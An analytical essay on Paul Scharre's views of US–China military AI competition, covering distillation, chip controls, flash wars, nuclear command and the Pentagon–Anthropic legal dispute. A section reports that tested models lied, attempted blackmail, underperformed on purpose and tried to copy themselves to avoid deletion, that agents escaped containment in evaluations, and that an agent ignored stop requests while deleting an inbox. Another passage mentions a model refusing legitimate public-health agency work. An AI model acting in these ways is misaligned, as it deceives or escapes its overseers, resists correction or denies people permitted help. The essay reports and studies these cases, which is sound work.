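Scharre describes the United States and China as being at "essentially technological parity" in AI. He attributes this mainly to distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, at a fraction of what the rival spent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large-scale attempts by foreign competitors to do this in breach of their terms of service. Scharre argues that Chinese companies have used distillation to make up for the advanced chips they cannot buy.

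Chips still matter in Scharre's revised account, because an army needs them to run AI as well as to train it. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the computing power can run roughly ten times as many copies. Scharre compares a country's total compute to factory capacity in the industrial age.

He therefore wants Washington to restore the ban on selling advanced chips to China, which the Trump administration relaxed in January 2026 for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. He also wants it to work with Japan and the Netherlands to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, but it has kept making progress with older ones. Hardware controls do little against distillation, so he wants Washington to sanction Chinese firms that do it illicitly and to protect American AI companies from antitrust liability when they warn one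 another about it.

Scharre doesn't expect any of this to stop AI from spreading. He hopes to extend a three-month lead to 18 months, which would give the military and cybersecurity experts more time to adopt new models. His description of the situation as parity is a little odd, given how much effort he thinks the gap is worth.

### Is a gap of a few months parity?

Epoch AI, a research group, produced the three-month estimate in October 2025 by comparing closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a rough stand-in for comparing the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese.

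Later estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched them. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

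The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put the cyber gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the gap.

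Scharre's best argument for calling this parity is historical. He cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the technology gap between the two sides averaged less than three years. On this view, most wars are between roughly equal opponents, and the side with better methods wins. But AI models improve much faster than tanks did, so a few months may now bring a lot of progress.

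How long each military takes to put a new model into service matters more than a lead of a few months. Suppose China gets an ability four months after the United States, but its forces need six months to field it and the Pentagon needs a year. China would then have it in use two months earlier. For planning, logistics and most other work that depends on retraining people, "parity" is a fair description.

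It is a poor one for cyberattacks, which need much less reorganisation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A model half a year behind can therefore still do serious harm, and defenders have roughly six months to prepare for what the leading models can already do.

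The gap may also grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the American models now give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, estimated that the gap could widen to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible. Their estimate supports Scharre's view of how much distillation has helped China, but also suggests parity was less settled than he made it sound in June.

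### How many chips China can get

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

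In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use and estimated how many chips were inside. The site's computing power is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

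Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve times Horinger's computing power. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, got most of its Nvidia computing power this way, according to Parekh, and it was vital for training Kimi K3. So Chinese models have stayed close to American ones partly because their developers used American chips, and not only because they copied American models' answers.

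Scharre's proposals in June dealt with selling chips and machines. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts renting them. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing centres have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Chinese users still have other ways to reach advanced chips, including leases through intermediaries, and it is too early to know how well the rule will work.

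Sales of the H200 have stopped as well, though Washington did not restore the ban. Scharre wrote that none of the approved chips had reached China as of April. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October from the chip family that includes the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Beijing had been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. This works against Scharre's 2023 aim of keeping China dependent on foreign chips, since a country that cannot count on buying them has a strong reason to make its own. For now, though, Huawei is too far behind to replace the lost supply.

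### Putting AI to use

If AI models spread within months, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best. Scharre's example is the aircraft carrier. Britain pioneered carriers but then put naval aviation under the Royal Air Force instead of the navy, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States.

Scharre sees similar trouble in today's US military services. The Air Force flew its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from bases at home, so its crews could work continuously. The Army insisted on sending its operators overseas, so about two-thirds of them were in the United States between deployments, not flying. The Navy turned its planned carrier drone into a tanker that refuels crewed fighters, which Scharre believes it did to protect pilots' jobs.

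Scharre credits the current Pentagon leadership with giving three million military and civilian staff access to AI models, which more than a million have used, but blames it for a quarrel with Anthropic that has turned many engineers against military work. He also wants the Pentagon to track its computing power, its active AI users and how much they use the models, as it already counts ships and aircraft. Because people can use AI heavily without getting much from it, he would also have the Pentagon measure whether the tools make work faster, cheaper or more accurate. The LessWrong reviewer had predicted that *Four Battlegrounds* would not persuade any large military to measure its power differently.

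Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, largely supports Scharre's view that adoption is hard. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces and the defence industry. He found that the US military still uses AI mostly for narrow jobs such as processing intelligence and choosing targets, and that drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. Entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base hold back wider use. A major war would remove many of these obstacles, but perhaps too late, because mass-producing autonomous drones would require substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes do not yet exist.

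Steckler also found that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success. This is harder to reconcile with Scharre's argument, because it means an army can adopt a tool well and still fare badly in the war. Steckler studied only the American military, so his evidence that the Pentagon is slow doesn't show whether China's armed forces are any quicker, a comparison on which Scharre's argument depends.

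Both men want the Pentagon to experiment more and tolerate more failure. Steckler would still keep testing and oversight, but modernise them, because he thinks soldiers will use AI only as far as they trust it.

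## Can rivals compete in military AI and keep humans in control?

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (March 2026), Scharre writes that the United States must speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI and also keep AI under human control. He warns that AI could speed up war until nobody controls it. Faster adoption and human control fit together easily in much of what armies do with AI, such as logistics and maintenance, but they conflict where an army adopts AI because people are too slow.

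### How fighting could outrun people

Scharre expects the pressure that put automatic guns on warships to spread. If one side sends thousands of drones that react to events by themselves, a defender who approves every shot will lose, so the defender automates too. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made worse but faster decisions. Fear of being slower is enough to make both sides automate, even if neither wants that result.

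The two sides' machines then have to react to each other. An army can test its drones against its best guess at the enemy's software, but not against the software itself, which is secret and may change overnight. In his October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared this to stock markets, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes", sudden collapses in prices. In a "flash war", one side's drones might fire at something ambiguous, the other side's drones would fire back, and the fighting would grow before either government knew how it had started.

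Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices swing too far. These work because an exchange can stop everyone at once, but nobody has that power over two armies. Commanders have traditionally relied on human judgment instead. They can tell a ship's captain to defend the ship but not start a war, and the captain will more or less understand. Scharre doubts that AI would understand such an order as reliably.

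Scharre himself gives good reasons to think a flash war on land or at sea would be slower than the name suggests, because missiles and aircraft still need time to travel. He thinks an exchange of missiles might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days, so leaders would have some chance to step in. He knows of no war that began purely by accident, and he doubts that a collision between American and Chinese drones would cause a full-scale war unless a leader wanted an excuse. He worries more that such incidents would make a crisis harder to calm. A government might not know whether its rival had meant to attack, and an angry public might demand a response.

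The stock-market comparison fits cyberspace much better, because Russian cyberattacks have already knocked out Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Cyberspace also provides some evidence that built-in limits help. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented damage elsewhere. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, and in 2017 it spread beyond Ukraine and did $10 billion of damage.

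Scharre would like militaries to build similar "human circuit breakers" into their weapons, so that a person must act before a weapon can go beyond set bounds. He also suggests an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. He accepts that such rules would not hold in wartime. A side whose drones wait for permission while the enemy's keep shooting has a strong reason to remove that requirement. During a tense peace, though, both sides may want to keep it.

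### Petrov and the control of nuclear weapons

One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov knew that the satellites behind the warning were new, and he didn't entirely trust them. He also thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

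Scharre inferred that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. It would not have considered whether a new satellite could be trusted, or understood how many people would die if it was wrong. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might well reason as Petrov did. Scharre conceded that it might, but asked how reliably. There is no data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train such a system on or to check its answers against. If it reported a 70 per cent chance of attack and explained why, the explanation might not reflect how it reached the number.

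The Soviet Union tried something like this in the 1980s with VRYAN, a computer system that looked for signs of an American surprise attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had incentives to send in reports, so they sent in bad ones. Scharre would instead use AI to make the case that an alarm is false. It could suggest checking whether a training tape or a scientific rocket had caused the alarm, and its errors would at least lean towards caution.

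In 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre wants Russia to join them and the governments to say what human control means in practice. The promise is hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but no country will let a rival inspect the software that runs its nuclear forces. Scharre replies that the United States should keep the promise whatever others do, because automating a nuclear launch would be unwise anyway. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States has given up even though some other countries may have small secret programmes.

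That is a good answer, but the promise covers only part of the danger. Under the 2024 statement, a president who has minutes to decide and believes a false warning is still in control. Petrov prevented a disaster because he distrusted his machine, and an officer who had seen a better machine be right for ten years might trust it. Scharre's more technical proposal may therefore matter as much as the diplomatic one. American doctrine already calls for two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to confirm a missile launch. Scharre suggests that high-risk uses of AI might likewise need two systems with different algorithms and training data.

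### The forecast and the events of 2026

Some Chinese military writers use the phrase "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat moves too fast for human control. In October 2025, Scharre thought that point was still decades away.

| Time from 2025 | What Scharre expected |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years | Many more drones, isolated uses of autonomous weapons, and targeting data that reaches artillery in minutes instead of hours |
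| 15 to 20 years | Small swarms, wider use of autonomous weapons, and AI that digests intelligence and suggests plans to commanders |
| 30 to 40 years | Something close to a battlefield singularity |
| Much sooner | Attackers and defenders in cyberspace hand control to machines |

Scharre based these dates on slow military adoption, not slow progress in AI. He said in the same interview that things he had expected by 2040 were already happening. But he guessed that entrenched habits and slow procurement kept the US military at least five years behind the leading AI, and possibly ten.

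Parts of the forecast already look too slow. The drones near Bakhmut picked their own targets around 2024, before he made the forecast. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, April 2026), he wrote that the US military had used AI in the war with Iran to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and put together strike packages. He had expected something close to this in 15 to 20 years, and it came within six months. He now expects AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, to work in logistics and offensive cyber operations within a few years.

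The later part of the forecast has held up better. Armies have not fielded large swarms that coordinate themselves, and the American shortage of cheap drones will not disappear quickly. In March Scharre still thought the whole change would probably take decades. But militaries can adopt software much faster than hardware. The Pentagon can give a new model to a million people who already have computers, whereas a swarm needs factories. People could therefore lose much of their control over targeting before they lose it over the weapons. For example, a commander who receives a thousand targets from a machine in a day may approve them all but check hardly any.

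### A race to adopt

Scharre says the United States and China are "clearly not" in an AI arms race. Scholars use that term for two rivals who push each other's military spending above normal levels, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. Bloomberg found that AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre calls the contest a race to adopt AI, because a small lead in models matters little when armies take years to use them.

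This is a fair correction about money, but it doesn't address the objection that the race framing harms safety. Tegmark's warning about ceding control to machines would apply even if neither country spent any more money. A race to adopt AI could even be more dangerous than a race to spend on it, because one way to win is to field models sooner after their release, which could mean less testing. Scharre himself speaks of a possible "arms race in speed", and he fears that China's military might field unreliable systems because it feels behind or because Xi has ordered it to.

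He does not think either country is bound to behave that way. People in Washington have told him that China will automate more readily because its leaders don't trust their own soldiers. But the Chinese officers he has met sounded as sceptical of AI as American ones, and wanted people to supervise it. If, as he argues, the advantage goes to whoever uses AI best, an army can take the time to test it.

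### When the software is the insider

Testing becomes harder if an AI system behaves well only while someone is checking. Scharre's March essay says that models in tests have lied, tried to blackmail users, deliberately performed badly and tried to copy themselves secretly to avoid deletion. He calls this a new kind of insider threat for militaries. An army vets people before giving them access to secrets and monitors them afterwards, and he thinks it will need ways to do both with AI.

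These results come from tests, so they show what models can do, not how often a fielded system would do it. But more recent incidents make them harder to dismiss. According to Ben Hayum's CNAS report *Sovereign Agents*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. A system can also be dangerous without scheming. Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent rapidly deleted her inbox while ignoring her requests to stop.

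Scharre would like the United States to spread good testing practice abroad, just as it already encourages other countries to have lawyers review new weapons. This is one of his more realistic proposals because it does not require a treaty. China would benefit from making its drones less accident-prone even if it never told anyone how it did it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought over who sets limits on military AI. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans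 and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two "red lines" and could not see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. American law does not ban autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 permits them, so the clause allowed more than Anthropic's terms did. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made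 its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

The Pentagon argues that a private company should not hold a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On that account, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses Claude, and no particular weapon was at stake.

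Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

Scharre agrees with the Pentagon that it needs the best AI quickly, and with Anthropic that current models are not always trustworthy. He thinks militaries will want rules because they want their weapons to work, and he doesn't argue that autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical. His March essay leaves open whether a supplier should be able to impose such rules.

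Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

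Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. So the second label still stands. Both courts ruled on the government's powers over a contractor, and neither decided whether a model like Claude is fit to choose targets.

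### Do safety rules slow adoption?

Scharre calls it a "fallacy" that policies or ethical worries are holding back military AI. He blames bureaucracy, slow procurement and military cultures that resist change. The history of Claude mostly supports him. The Pentagon adopted it with both red lines in place, and Lin found that, outside the contract talks, Anthropic had heard only praise from its government users. But the company had to go through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects.

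In one case, a safeguard did get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners had largely fixed the problem by early 2026. The Pentagon was using a separate version built for national security.

The dispute over the rules probably slowed adoption more than the rules themselves did. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. *Dispatch from Anthropic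 v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a remedy Congress considered that July, a defence bill provision that would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

Still, the Pentagon gave up little under a ban on two uses that it says it never planned. Testing takes time with every weapon, and here Scharre's distinction between safety rules and bureaucracy blurs, because the Directive's senior review of autonomous weapons is both. His better argument is that skipping such checks can lose more time than it saves. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

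He is probably right about the Pentagon as it works now, but his claim would become less true if his own reforms succeeded. Suppose buying a system takes four years and testing it takes six months. Dropping the tests would save only a ninth of the time. If reformers cut the buying to six months, testing would account for half of the delay, and commanders would have much more reason to resent it. Scharre therefore wants testing to speed up too. Faster testing would help with faults in the Pentagon's own software, but it cannot show how a weapon will react to enemy software that the testers have never seen.
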